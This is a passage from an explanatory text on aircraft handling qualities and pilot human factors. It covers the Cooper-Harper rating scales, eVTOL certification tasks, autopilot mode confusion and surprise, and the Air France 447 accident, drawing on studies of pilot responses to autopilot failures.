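Both methods treat the aircraft's response as proportional to the stick input, so they do not account for saturated actuators like the Gripen's. The open-loop onset point criterion covers that case. Engineers find the lowest frequency at which a large command drives the actuator to its top speed. For the ±10° command and 15°/s actuator described earlier, that is 15/10, or 1.5 rad/s. They then check whether the loop has enough margin at that frequency to absorb the lag that saturation adds.

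Good numbers on each axis do not guarantee that an aircraft handles well. Cooper and Harper (1969) point out in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* that researchers usually develop a limit for one characteristic while keeping all the others satisfactory. A real aircraft may be mediocre in several ways at once, and the combined effect is not simply the sum of the individual effects.

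### The Cooper-Harper scale

Measured accuracy can mislead too. According to Cooper and Harper, a pilot can achieve nearly the same precision in very different aircraft by working harder in the bad ones, which leaves less attention for other duties. Their scale therefore combines performance with effort. The pilot answers up to three questions after a defined task:

1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
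2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If so, it is 1, 2 or 3.

The pilot then picks a rating within the group by judging compensation, the extra effort needed to make up for the aircraft's deficiencies. Engineers commonly sort the ratings into three levels.

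| Level | Rating | What the pilot found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Excellent: desired performance without compensation |
| 1 | 2 | Good: desired performance without compensation |
| 1 | 3 | Fair: desired performance with minimal compensation |
| 2 | 4 | Desired performance with moderate compensation |
| 2 | 5 | Adequate performance with considerable compensation |
| 2 | 6 | Adequate performance with extensive compensation |
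| 3 | 7 | Adequate performance out of reach, but control not in question |
| 3 | 8 | Considerable compensation needed to keep control |
| 3 | 9 | Intense compensation needed to keep control |
| None | 10 | Loss of control during part of the task |

Suppose a pilot has to make constant, annoying corrections to hold a hover within the desired limits. The aircraft is controllable and the workload is tolerable, but the pilot wants an improvement, so the rating must be 4, 5 or 6. It is a 4 because the pilot achieves the desired performance with moderate compensation.

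Cooper and Harper allow half ratings such as 4.5, but discourage 3.5 and 6.5, because a pilot who gives one of these avoids deciding which group the aircraft belongs in. They also insist on collecting the pilot's comments during or straight after the task. A designer can tell from a rating of 5 that something is wrong, but not what to change.

### Rating a tendency to oscillate

Cooper and Harper's report also contains a six-step scale for pilot-induced oscillation:

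| Rating | What happens | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tendency towards undesirable motions | Nothing |
| 2 | Abrupt manoeuvres or tight control tend to cause undesirable motions | Adjust technique |
| 3 | Abrupt manoeuvres or tight control easily cause undesirable motions | Sacrifice performance or work considerably harder |
| 4 | Abrupt manoeuvres or tight control tend to cause oscillations | Reduce gain or abandon the task |
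| 5 | Abrupt manoeuvres or tight control tend to cause growing oscillations | Release or freeze the stick |
| 6 | A disturbance or normal control may cause growing oscillations | Release or freeze the stick |

Oscillation ratings do not correspond to Cooper-Harper ratings of the same number. With a Cooper-Harper rating of 4, the pilot can still achieve the desired performance, whereas an oscillation rating of 4 means that the pilot may have to give up the task. An oscillation rating of 5 or 6 is especially serious close to the ground.

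### A climb of 25 feet

Both scales need a defined task. A handling qualities task element is a short standard manoeuvre with numerical limits for desired and adequate performance. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* advises choosing tasks that are repeatable, include realistic distractions and require control inputs fast enough to stress the system.

One example is the vertical reposition, in which the pilot starts from a steady hover, climbs 25 feet, holds for 5 seconds and returns to the original height. In *Flight Simulation-Driven Research into Simplified Vehicle Operations for Urban Air Mobility*, Chakraborty, Comer and colleagues (2023) used it at Auburn University to compare two sets of eVTOL controls in simulators. They adapted it from a 2021 draft that its developers had sent to members of the eVTOL Flight Test Council.

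| Requirement | Desired | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | ±3 ft | ±6 ft |
| Height at start and finish | ±3 ft | ±6 ft |
| Heading | ±5° | ±10° |
| Total time | 20–24 s or less | 25–29 s or less |
| Oscillation | No undesirable motions that affect the task | No out-of-phase oscillation |

The time limit determines how fast the pilot must fly. A 24-second run with a 5-second hold leaves at most 19 seconds for two 25-foot legs, an average of about 160 feet per minute. Auburn's controls could command 1,500 feet per minute, so the pilot needs only about a tenth of full deflection to fly at that average speed. The task therefore mainly tests small control movements near the centre, where an over-sensitive control causes trouble. The position and heading limits show whether a climb command also disturbs another axis, which is a risk when one hand controls both climb and sideways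 movement.

If a pilot descends 5 feet below the original height, corrects once and settles, the error is outside the desired limit but inside the adequate limit of ±6 feet. If the aircraft instead keeps swinging 4 feet above and below the target, with each correction arriving late enough to sustain the swing, it also stays within ±6 feet, and a test that recorded only height errors would pass it. However, it fails even the adequate standard because of the out-of-phase oscillation.

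### Ratings from people who do not know the scale

Auburn's 21 participants included flight instructors, other pilots and students, and people who had never flown. Since many of them might not know the Cooper-Harper scale, the researchers gave them a questionnaire that followed the scale's decision tree in everyday language, then worked out the ratings afterwards. If a participant found the aircraft controllable but had to "work intensely" to keep control, the rating was 9. It was 4 if they reported "minor but annoying deficiencies" and 2 if they called the flight characteristics "good".

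The procedure keeps the order of the decisions but changes some of their content. The questionnaire asked about "control corrections" instead of compensation and dropped the distinction between desired and adequate performance. Participants also did not know the numerical limits, so those who said they had performed "adequately" were applying their own standard. Their briefing, reproduced in Chakraborty's *Piloted Simulation Based Assessment of Simplified Vehicle Operations for Urban Air Mobility*, told them to line up black balls with yellow squares on boards ahead and to the right, and to hold for about 5 seconds, but it gave no time limit or tolerance in feet.

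One flight instructor's results show how far these ratings can diverge from measured performance. In the first simulator, the instructor's answers produced a 1, the best possible rating, although the aircraft was within the adequate height limits only 79% of the time. In the second, the aircraft stayed within those limits throughout, but the answers produced a 4. Cooper and Harper give pilots some room to interpret brief excursions, but a test pilot who knew the limits would have struggled to justify a 1 in the first simulator.

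Using non-pilots is consistent with Cooper and Harper's advice that pilots judge an aircraft by their own skill and training, and that researchers study the effect of skill by recruiting people with different, representative levels of experience. But raters must also judge whether an aircraft is good enough for its intended role, and someone who has never flown has little idea what that role involves. A beginner's rating of 2 is useful evidence that the task felt easy, while a test pilot's 2 also draws on experience of other aircraft and of demands that the task left out. Derived ratings are most useful for comparing two control systems flown by the same person, and are much weaker evidence that a design has reached Level 1.

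### How far to trust the number

Raters can disagree widely. In one Auburn simulator, 14 participants gave Level 1 ratings for a pirouette, a sideways circle flown with the nose pointing at the centre, while four gave Level 3 ratings. Some spread is natural in such a mixed group, but Cooper and Harper usually trace large disagreements among evaluation pilots to poor preparation, such as an unclear task or different ideas about what the rating covers.

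*Development and Evaluation of Mission Task Elements for Certification of Aircraft* (Hoffler, Duerksen and colleagues, 2023) concludes that evaluators need enough training to be proficient in an unfamiliar aircraft before they rate it. The paper describes an FAA test pilot's first attempt to slow down and land a simulated eVTOL in a 17-knot crosswind. The pilot declared the aircraft uncontrollable, which would be a rating of 10. After some instruction and practice, the task was manageable, though still difficult.

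Two well-trained pilots may still rate the same aircraft differently because they work at different gains. In the earlier example with 0.4 s of delay, the gentler pilot might rate the aircraft a 5 and the more aggressive one, who loses control, a 10, and both ratings would be accurate. Tight performance limits reduce this difference by making both pilots work hard, but they do not remove it.

Averaging the ratings hides the disagreement. Cooper and Harper accept that their scale is ordinal, meaning that its numbers are in order but not necessarily evenly spaced. If three pilots give a 2 and a fourth, who lost control, gives a 10, the mean is 4. On the scale, that describes an aircraft with minor deficiencies, which none of the pilots reported.

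Hoffler and colleagues give the example of four pilots accelerating in level flight on autopilot. Three have no significant trouble, but the fourth pilot's aircraft suddenly dives 150 feet before recovering. The design is unacceptable if the pilots find that a control reached its limit in slightly different conditions, but it may be fine if the aircraft flew through another's wake. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so the pilots have to discuss what happened to identify the cause. Testers should therefore report every rating with its comments and investigate outliers.

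### What an announced task leaves out

Before a vertical reposition, the pilot knows which way the aircraft will move, has a hand on the right control and is looking at the target. The rating describes how hard the aircraft is to fly under those conditions. It does not cover noticing an unexpected failure, working out what has failed or choosing a response.

Cooper and Harper left failures out of their scale for a related reason. A pilot evaluating an aircraft with a failed system rates that condition separately and assumes it lasts for the whole task. The rating shows whether a pilot who already knows about the failure can keep flying. Good handling still helps, because sudden disturbances generally affect ratings less in an aircraft that handles well.

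Cooper and Harper call for surprise and stress when studying the moment of failure. Ideally, researchers would introduce many failures at random while the pilot is absorbed in another task. Without real surprise, the evaluation pilot has to imitate it by waiting before reacting. Researchers then have to assume the length of that delay, even though it may be what they need to measure. Test pilots who expect failures are also unlikely to show how long an unprepared line pilot would take to react.

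### Task elements in eVTOL certification

Military buyers use task elements and ratings to decide whether an aircraft suits its mission. *Towards Handling Qualities and Automation Assessment for Certification of eVTOL Aircraft* explains that the FAA has the narrower task of deciding, yes or no, whether an aircraft meets a minimum safety standard.

Hoffler and colleagues tried to adapt the Cooper-Harper tree to decide whether an aircraft meets the rule against requiring exceptional pilot skill. In their version, a rating of 4 or better clearly meets the rule, a 5 or 6 may or may not, and a 7 or worse normally does not. The ratings are not included in the certification report. Pandemic restrictions prevented a trial, and the authors disagreed about the adapted tree's value. The author with extensive certification experience thought it would add cost and no benefit, while one with a long military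 background wanted ratings used much as the armed forces use them.

Simulator work by Hoffler and colleagues also exposed a weakness of fixed test scripts. From a climb at about 80 knots, a pilot commanded a steep descent and, about a second later, zero speed. The aircraft descended normally. With the same two commands in reverse order, the lift rotors started, the aircraft slowed through 60 knots and the nose dropped uncontrollably. The pilot hit the simulator's emergency stop. The fault appeared only around 60 knots in descents steeper than 12°, so a script that used only the first order would have missed it. The researchers recommend letting evaluators vary the timing, size and order of their inputs, especially near changes of control mode.

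European guidance formally uses both ratings and manoeuvres. EUROCAE's *Guidance on VTOL Flight Control Handling Qualities Verification* (2024) lists flight test manoeuvres that supply evidence for the Modified Handling Qualities Rating Method, which is part of the European regulator EASA's proposed route to compliance. In July 2025, EASA added to the wider set of compliance methods with its *Fourth Publication of Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL*, but held back one heavily revised item for another consultation.

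A week later, the FAA issued its own circular for powered-lift aircraft, the category that includes eVTOLs. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *FAA AC more specificity for eVTOL TC applicants* notes that meeting the circular's criteria is one acceptable way to show compliance, so manufacturers can still propose others. According to FLYING's *FAA Releases Powered-Lift Certification Guidance*, the criteria cover battery-powered aircraft carrying up to six passengers and weighing up to 12,500 pounds, and the FAA can demand more of unusual designs. The eVTOL developer Joby, then nearing the final stages of certification, told AIN (2025) that the guidance matched its existing approach. Regulators still have to judge whether the chosen tasks are demanding enough for each design.

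## How pilots lose track of what the automation is doing

In service, unlike in a handling test, a pilot may be monitoring an autopilot when the aircraft does something unexpected. The pilot must then work out what is happening before deciding how to move the stick. Even a skilled correction will fail if it responds to the wrong problem.

### From expectation to mistaken action

An autopilot has many modes, which are settings for tasks such as holding an altitude or descending at a fixed rate. Pilots can't follow every calculation behind these modes, so they rely on a mental model, a simplified idea of what the automation does and when.

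Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots and their automation in the 1990s, developed the idea of mode awareness. A pilot with mode awareness knows which mode is active, what the aircraft will do in it and what could make it change. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) draw on later work by Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings to explain that surprises occur because more complex systems and modes make it harder for pilots to see how the automation is flying the aircraft.

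Where pilots look also depends on their mental model of the automation. A pilot who is sure the autopilot is following the correct descent path has little reason to keep checking the mode display. Boeing marks each mode change with a temporary green box on the main flight display, yet its research found that 30–40% of changes go unnoticed, according to AeroSafety World (2008).

Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether airline pilots would notice a wrong mode during simulated approaches. On one approach, an experimenter engaged vertical speed mode, and the aircraft descended rapidly below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the high descent rate until the aircraft was well off the path.

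A pilot who selects the wrong mode can descend much faster than intended. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3° descent path requires about 740 feet per minute. If the pilot intends to select 3° but selects 3,000 feet per minute instead, the aircraft will descend about four times as fast, and from 1,500 feet it will reach the ground in 30 seconds instead of about two minutes.

Once pilots notice that something is wrong, they have to work out why. According to Landman and colleagues, people interpret what they see through frames, which are structures of related knowledge and procedures. If new information does not fit the current frame, pilots may have to switch to another, which the researchers call reframing. Reframing takes mental effort and is harder under stress. Pilots who fail to reframe correctly may become confused or adopt another wrong frame, and then try to correct a problem that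 does not exist.

A pilot may also get stuck when stress interferes with the thinking needed to resolve a surprise. Vlaskamp (2026) calls this "cognitive lockup."

Some field evidence supports this account. *Models of Automation surprise* uses reports from operations to compare two theories. In the first, a surprise is a failure of an individual's thinking. In the second, it is part of how people and equipment together make sense of a situation. The data fitted the second theory well. If that theory is right, investigators need to examine what the displays and the other pilot contributed, as well as what the surprised pilot missed.

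### Mode confusion, surprise and startle

Mode confusion can last for minutes without causing alarm. For example, a pilot may believe that the autopilot will level off at 5,000 feet when the active mode will take the aircraft lower. The pilot is surprised only when he or she sees the aircraft descend past 5,000 feet.

Startle is a brief physical reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, such as a loud bang. It can occur separately from surprise. Even an expected bang can make someone jump, and a pilot who slowly realises that the aircraft is off course can be surprised without being startled.

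Startle and surprise may impair a pilot in different ways. In Landman and colleagues' model, startle impairs a pilot by suddenly raising stress, which can affect both thinking and control movements, while surprise does so by requiring the effort of reframing. It is important to study them separately because a real emergency often produces both at once. Chen (2026) designed an experiment to measure these effects separately. In a moving simulator of a twin-propeller aircraft, 26 pilots each flew eight scenarios intended to produce different amounts of startle and surprise. They also performed a listening task, which measures how well a pilot can still process information while dealing with the event. Chen expected both reactions to harm performance on this task.

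Landman and colleagues point out that most surprises in the cockpit do no harm. However, EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* reports that surprise worsened the outcome of more than 70% of the accidents reviewed, including some it did not start. That figure doesn't measure how dangerous a typical surprise is, because a review of accidents leaves out the many flights on which a surprised crew recovered.

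Automation can surprise a pilot even when it works as designed. Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015), in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*, studied an "impossible descent", in which the pilot commands a descent but the autopilot levels the aircraft off to protect its speed. Selecting the descent again does not help if the speed is still the obstacle. The pilots' attention narrowed to the surprising information, although the cause was the conflict between the speed and the selected descent. Dehais and colleagues sought to remedy this by identifying the conflict for the pilot while it was happening.

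### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Landman and colleagues tested whether surprise alone makes pilots worse at recovering from a stall when they have just practised it. They tested 20 working airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flight hours. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to reduce this angle, even if the aircraft is already descending.

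After a briefing on the FAA's recovery procedure, each pilot practised eight recoveries in a motion simulator. They repeated the last one until they could lower the nose quickly without triggering the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. This took two or three attempts on average.

Each pilot then faced the same stall twice while flying by hand, once expecting it and once not. The simulator moved the trim nose-up and, at the same time, produced a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. None of the pilots noticed the trim change. Half the pilots had the expected stall first and half the unexpected one, so that practice would not favour either condition.

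The researchers told the pilots that the expected stall would happen as they crossed a landmark. Before the unexpected stall, they said that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of motion, had begun. Just before that stall, they asked the pilots to rate their sickness on a scale displayed beside the throttles, which drew their eyes away from the flight instruments.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who met the standard, stall expected | Pilots who met the standard, stall unexpected |
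|---|---|---|
| Disconnect automatic thrust before moving the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before using strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose low enough for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Fourteen pilots met fewer standards when the stall was unexpected, six met the same number and none met more. On average, pilots took 4.1 seconds to make their first response instead of 2.0, and lost 1,693 feet instead of 1,508.

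The pilots' ratings suggest that surprise had more to do with this than fear did. On a scale from 0 to 10, average surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and startle from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, not a significant increase. Heart rate increased by about 14 beats per minute in both conditions.

The distraction may have caused some of the poorer performance. A pilot who looks up late finds the aircraft deeper in the stall, perhaps with one wing already dropping, which gives more reason to use roll control immediately. The pilots were also far from fully trained, since half of them failed to keep the nose low enough even when they expected the stall. All 20 recovered safely in both conditions. The experiment shows that surprise can disrupt a recently practised procedure, but not whether thorough training would prevent this.

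*Keep Calm and Reframe*, Landman, Groen and colleagues' plain-language summary of the Dutch research, warns that even a minor surprise can prompt reflexes instead of analysis. The pilots in the experiment knew they were in a simulator and would face unusual events, but the crew of Air France flight 447 had no such preparation.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was resting when the trouble began. The co-pilot at the controls had 2,936 flight hours, 807 of them on the A330, and the other co-pilot had 6,547, with 4,479 on the A330. This account follows the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

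Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The measured speeds dropped and became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a reduced control law called alternate 2B. The probes began working again within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The table shows what the crew could have inferred as this happened, though it is much easier to see afterwards.

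| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened | What a pilot could have inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The aircraft rolled to the right | It needed gentle roll corrections and little change in pitch |
| 5–8 s | The stall warning sounded twice, briefly | Stall protection was off and the nose was too high |
| 11 s | The co-pilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds" | The crew should set known pitch and thrust values |
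| 31 s | The left airspeed display recovered, showing a loss of about 50 knots | The climb was using up speed, so the aircraft had to descend |
| 46 s | The stall warning became continuous, and shaking followed | The nose had to come down at once |
| 1 min 40 s | The warning stopped while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The aircraft was still stalled |

The change of control law left the sidestick with different response types in pitch and roll. Forward and backward movements still commanded load factor, so the aircraft would roughly hold its path without pilot input. Sideways movements, which normally command a roll rate, now moved the control surfaces directly. The flying pilot had to correct the roll, but made large inputs, almost from stop to stop, that kept the aircraft rocking. BEA attributes the oscillation to surprise and to the time the pilot needed to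 adapt to the unusual law at high altitude.

The pilot also pulled back, raising the nose to 11° within about ten seconds. The BEA simulated the flight without pilot input and found only small changes in pitch and height. The reason for the pull is uncertain. The faulty speed readings had disturbed the altitude calculation, so the display showed a false loss of about 300 feet, and the pilot may have been trying to regain that height. Startle may have made the input larger, but it does not easily explain why the pilot kept pulling.

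At cruising height, such a climb quickly uses up speed. Suppose an aircraft is flying at a true airspeed of 461 knots, and its thrust exactly balances its drag. Conservation of energy gives the new speed after it climbs a height h:

v² = v₀² − 2gh

In a climb of 3,000 feet, the speed v falls from 461 to about 380 knots. The A330 climbed about that far, with its thrust initially set too low even for level flight. In cruise, its angle of attack was only about 1.5° below the angle that triggers the stall warning.

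In normal law, the A330 prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate law it only warns of one. The more experienced co-pilot read out the change of law, but the BEA thinks the pilot who was flying may not have understood what it meant. A pilot who still believes that the aircraft cannot stall has a reason to dismiss a stall warning as false. With the autopilot already off, this would be mode confusion about the flight controls.

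The cockpit displays made it harder for the crew to work out what had gone wrong. The computers had rejected the airspeed data, but the crew received no message about this. The pilots saw only a list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and a maximum speed but no minimum speed. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

The flight director bars disappeared several times and could return in a different mode. Shortly before the continuous stall warning, they returned in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The pilot may have followed them, believing they would hold the cruising altitude.

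Several clues also suggested that the aircraft was too fast. As the airspeed display recovered, the sudden rise in the reading made the speed trend arrow indicate acceleration. Pilots had learned to associate shaking with both stalls and excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The flying pilot said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced thrust to idle, though he had earlier selected maximum thrust, which suits a stall better. A pilot switching between two explanations would be expected to take conflicting actions like these.

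After the continuous stall warning began, the automatic trim moved the tail surface from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there, which helped to keep the nose high. In this control law, the A330 can slow into a stall with the stick at neutral. The pilot therefore did not have to pull harder and harder as the aircraft slowed, which in an older aeroplane would have been a warning.

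Then the stall warning became misleading. The computers treat the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, to prevent false warnings when the airflow is too weak. The A330 was so deeply stalled that the measured speeds fell below this limit and the warning stopped. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again, and pulling back could silence it. At least twice, the pilot pulled back after the warning returned, although nobody can be sure that the sound was the reason.

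The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, shortly before the warning stopped. He had not seen the climb, and his colleagues told him that they had lost control and did not understand why. The warning then started and stopped repeatedly, which made the diagnosis even harder. To recover by this time, the crew would have had to understand the stall and push the nose down very firmly, and even that may not have worked.

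### Poor displays or poor training

BEA blamed a combination of factors, including the displays and the training. The best evidence on how much each contributed comes from 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s from five airlines lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. BEA found no sign that any of these crews had applied the unreliable airspeed procedure, in which pilots switch off the automatic systems and set known pitch and thrust values. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly. In a wider set of accounts from crews in similar events, many pilots found the stall warning surprising and inconsistent with the situation.

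When crews from several airlines miss the same diagnosis in the same family of aircraft, the displays are an obvious possible cause, but the crews may also have shared a gap in their training. Both Air France co-pilots had practised an airspeed failure in the simulator within the previous few months, but at low altitude and without the stream of messages they met over the Atlantic. They had learned the procedure but not how to recognise that they needed it in this situation.

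The displays alone do not explain the loss of control, since other pilots kept control despite poor information. All 13 earlier aircraft stayed within their flight limits, and apart from deliberate descents their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. In another case, in 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 made large nose-up inputs after the autopilot disconnected. They pushed the nose down strongly when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude changed by less than 600 feet. However, BEA could study only events for which it had enough data.

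The Air France co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where a small change in pitch has a large effect. The lack of training probably contributed to their excessive inputs, but it may not have been the main difference between them and the crews who kept control, because turbulence, timing and individual reactions also varied. On this evidence, the displays best explain why so many crews failed to identify the problem, but weak preparation for manual flight better explains this crew's dangerous first inputs.

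A controlled experiment could test whether the displays or the training is the main problem. During a simulated high-altitude cruise, pilots would unexpectedly lose reliable airspeed readings. Some would have the original displays, and others would have a version that identifies the bad airspeed data and removes the flight director bars. Half of each group would first practise hand-flying at high altitude and handling several kinds of airspeed failure. If the displays are the main problem, the new version should help even pilots who had no extra practice. If training is the main problem, pilots who practised should do well even with the original displays. If only pilots with both the new displays and the practice do well, each remedy depends on the other.

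In *A New Interface To Cope With Unreliable Airspeed Indications*, Fabre, Braca and colleagues tested an interface that shows suitable pitch and thrust values on the main flight display, so that the pilot does not have to look back and forth between two parts of the cockpit. Participants used it during a simulated loss of airspeed indications on take-off, while the researchers tracked their eye movements. This kind of test is better suited to measuring how easily pilots can fly without airspeed indications than whether they can recognise a confusing failure in cruise.

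Neither remedy is likely to be enough by itself. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015), an analysis of incident reports, concludes that surprises have many causes, including sensors, weather and air traffic control, and that no single measure prevents them all. EASA warns that traditional scenario training alone cannot "inoculate" pilots, because almost anything can trigger a surprise.

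The proposed experiment should also include a run in which the pilots know that the airspeed indication will fail. Pilots who cope with the announced failure but not the unexpected one already have the necessary flying skill. Repeating the same exercise would do little for them, because they lack a way to recognise the failure when it comes without warning.

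## What training and experience change when something goes wrong

Both Air France co-pilots had practised an airspeed failure, but they did not recognise the real one. If recognising a fault is a separate skill from handling it, pilots who often meet unusual faults should be better at recognising them. Test pilots are a natural group to study because they fly new and modified aircraft near the aircraft's limits and meet failures that many airline pilots never see.

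### Test pilots and airline captains

*Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how eight test pilots and eight airline pilots handled three abnormal events in an Airbus A320 simulator. All 16 had been A320 captains. They first flew normally for half an hour to get used to the simulator, and an instructor sat beside them as the supporting pilot.

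In the first event, wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, triggered a flashing light and a spoken warning during take-off. The pilot had to apply full thrust and then hold the nose 18° up until the aircraft reached 2,000 feet. In the second, the horizontal tail jammed during an approach and an alert appeared at once.

In the third event, the pitot probes became blocked at 5,000 feet without an alert, so the pilot had to notice that the airspeed reading did not match what the aircraft was doing. The pilot then had to adjust the thrust, level off, and climb by hand to 20,000 feet using pitch angles from the manual.

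| Event | What the researchers timed | Test pilots | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear, announced | Alert to full thrust | 3.96 s | 4.05 s |
| Jammed tail, announced | Alert to pressing the trim control | 5.54 s | 4.86 s |
| Unreliable airspeed, no alert | Blockage to levelling off | 23.38 s | 42.63 s |

Only the airspeed difference was statistically significant. The paper says at one point that the test pilots were also significantly faster in wind shear, but its own statistics show no significant difference there (P = 0.811).

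With only eight pilots in each group, a small difference could easily have been missed. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true gap in either announced event is unlikely to be more than about a second and a half, whereas the observed gap in the unannounced event was 19 seconds. Expertise therefore seems to have mattered most when pilots had to find the fault themselves.

The airspeed time ended only when the aircraft was level, so it includes deciding what to do and doing it, as well as noticing the problem. The test pilots also flew more accurately by hand. Their average pitch error was 2.3° in the wind shear climb, compared with 3.6° for the airline pilots, and 7.7° compared with 10.4° in the long climb without airspeed. Some of the 19 seconds may therefore reflect better handling. On the jammed-tail approach, however, both groups landed within about 4 knots of the target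 speed on average.

The test pilots had more flight experience, averaging 10,682 hours to the airline pilots' 7,252. According to Zheng and colleagues, a test pilot must also have reached instructor level and completed a 50-week course. The 19-second difference could come from the flight hours, the selection, the course or the daily work.

The test pilots were slightly slower to respond to the jammed tail. Zheng and colleagues suggest that they may have spent longer looking for the underlying cause before following the manual. If so, a slower first action is not always a worse one.

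### Emergencies that do not look like the exercise

Comparing two groups of pilots always leaves such doubts. Another approach is to test the same pilots and change how the emergency appears. Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, did this with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes the results.

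*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise effects* reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off when these emergencies matched the ones in training. The pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in ways they had not practised. The review adds that pilots took longer to respond when an event surprised them.

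These emergencies are among the most rehearsed in airline flying, so the pilots knew the procedures. Geven argued that they had lacked practice in recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. A perfect score in a standard check may therefore be a poor guide to how the same pilot would cope with an emergency on an ordinary flight.

Reminding pilots of a procedure does not ensure that they follow it. In one scenario of an FAA simulator experiment, *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the stall recovery they had been briefed on, and fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

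### When the autopilot goes wrong

Private pilots and others in general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the armed forces, may get no practice at all. When Beringer and Harris (1997) studied autopilot malfunctions for the FAA in *Automation in General Aviation*, no US rule required pilots to train on an autopilot before using one.

Beringer and Harris ran two experiments, with 29 and 24 pilots, in a fixed simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a single-engine aeroplane. All the pilots could fly on instruments and had used autopilots. The researchers told them the study was about routine autopilot use, then introduced four malfunctions during a flight of just over an hour.

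| Malfunction | How it developed | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Roll motor runs to its limit | 12–15° of bank per second | 3.1 s to disconnect the autopilot |
| Autopilot commands too much bank | 6° per second | 8.5 s to disconnect the autopilot |
| Pitch sensor fails | 0.2° per second | 15.4 s to disconnect the autopilot |
| Attitude indicator drifts | Slowly, with the autopilot following the false reading | 34.8 s to a first diagnosis |

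Pilots took longer to respond to subtler faults. Some responses were also much slower than the median. In the most violent roll failure, half the pilots disconnected the autopilot within about 3 seconds, but one took 43 seconds.

Much of the spread in response times came from what pilots chose to do. When the autopilot commanded too much bank, 18 of the 29 pilots disconnected it straight away, taking 5.9 seconds on average. Ten kept it engaged and flew against it by hand, and they took 26.3 seconds to disconnect it. Nearly half overrode the autopilot in a slower roll failure, and more than half did so when the pitch sensor failed. Three of these pilots never diagnosed the pitch failure and kept flying with the autopilot engaged.

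Overriding an autopilot is risky because many autopilots also control the trim. If the pilot holds the nose up against the autopilot for more than a few seconds, the autopilot may trim the nose further down, so the pilot has to pull harder and harder. But overriding did little harm in the first experiment, where the faults were fairly gentle. Only one aircraft banked past 60°, and none reached a dangerous speed. Some organisations prefer pilots to work with an autopilot that has a mild fault, and owners may want to observe the fault so they can describe it to a mechanic.

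The second experiment included a fault that got worse the longer the pilot took to respond: the trim motor ran steadily towards nose-down. At first the autopilot's elevator motor held the nose up, which hid the problem. To stop the trim permanently, the pilot had to pull its circuit breaker. Holding down the disconnect button would stop it temporarily, but pressing and releasing the button would not.

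Thirteen of the 24 pilots (54%) reached the point of hitting the ground or exceeding the speed limit, and the researchers froze the simulator. In one climb, the nose went from 2.6° above the horizon to 18° below it in under seven seconds. Half the pilots first responded within about 6 seconds, but the median time to pull the breaker was 16 seconds. Most started with the right kind of action but did not complete the response quickly enough.

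A warning tone did not obviously help. Seven of the 13 failures happened with the tone and six without it, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. In the first experiment, two pilots never heard the tone, possibly because they had lost some high-frequency hearing. The trim failure was a deliberate worst case, since the real autopilot disconnects itself when the trim runs away.

Beringer and Harris found no significant link between flight hours and performance in their second experiment, in which pilots had between 290 and 10,000 hours. In their first experiment, pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently responded faster to three of the four malfunctions. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, so the time since the last failure accounted for roughly 14–29% of the variation in response time.

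In the slow roll failure, however, pilots with more instruction in the past two years took longer to disconnect the autopilot (correlation 0.73). Many of them flew for a living and chose to fly through the fault. Their training may have given them the confidence to keep diagnosing it, which is reasonable in a slow roll but could be fatal with runaway trim.

### Hand-flying and the thinking that supports it

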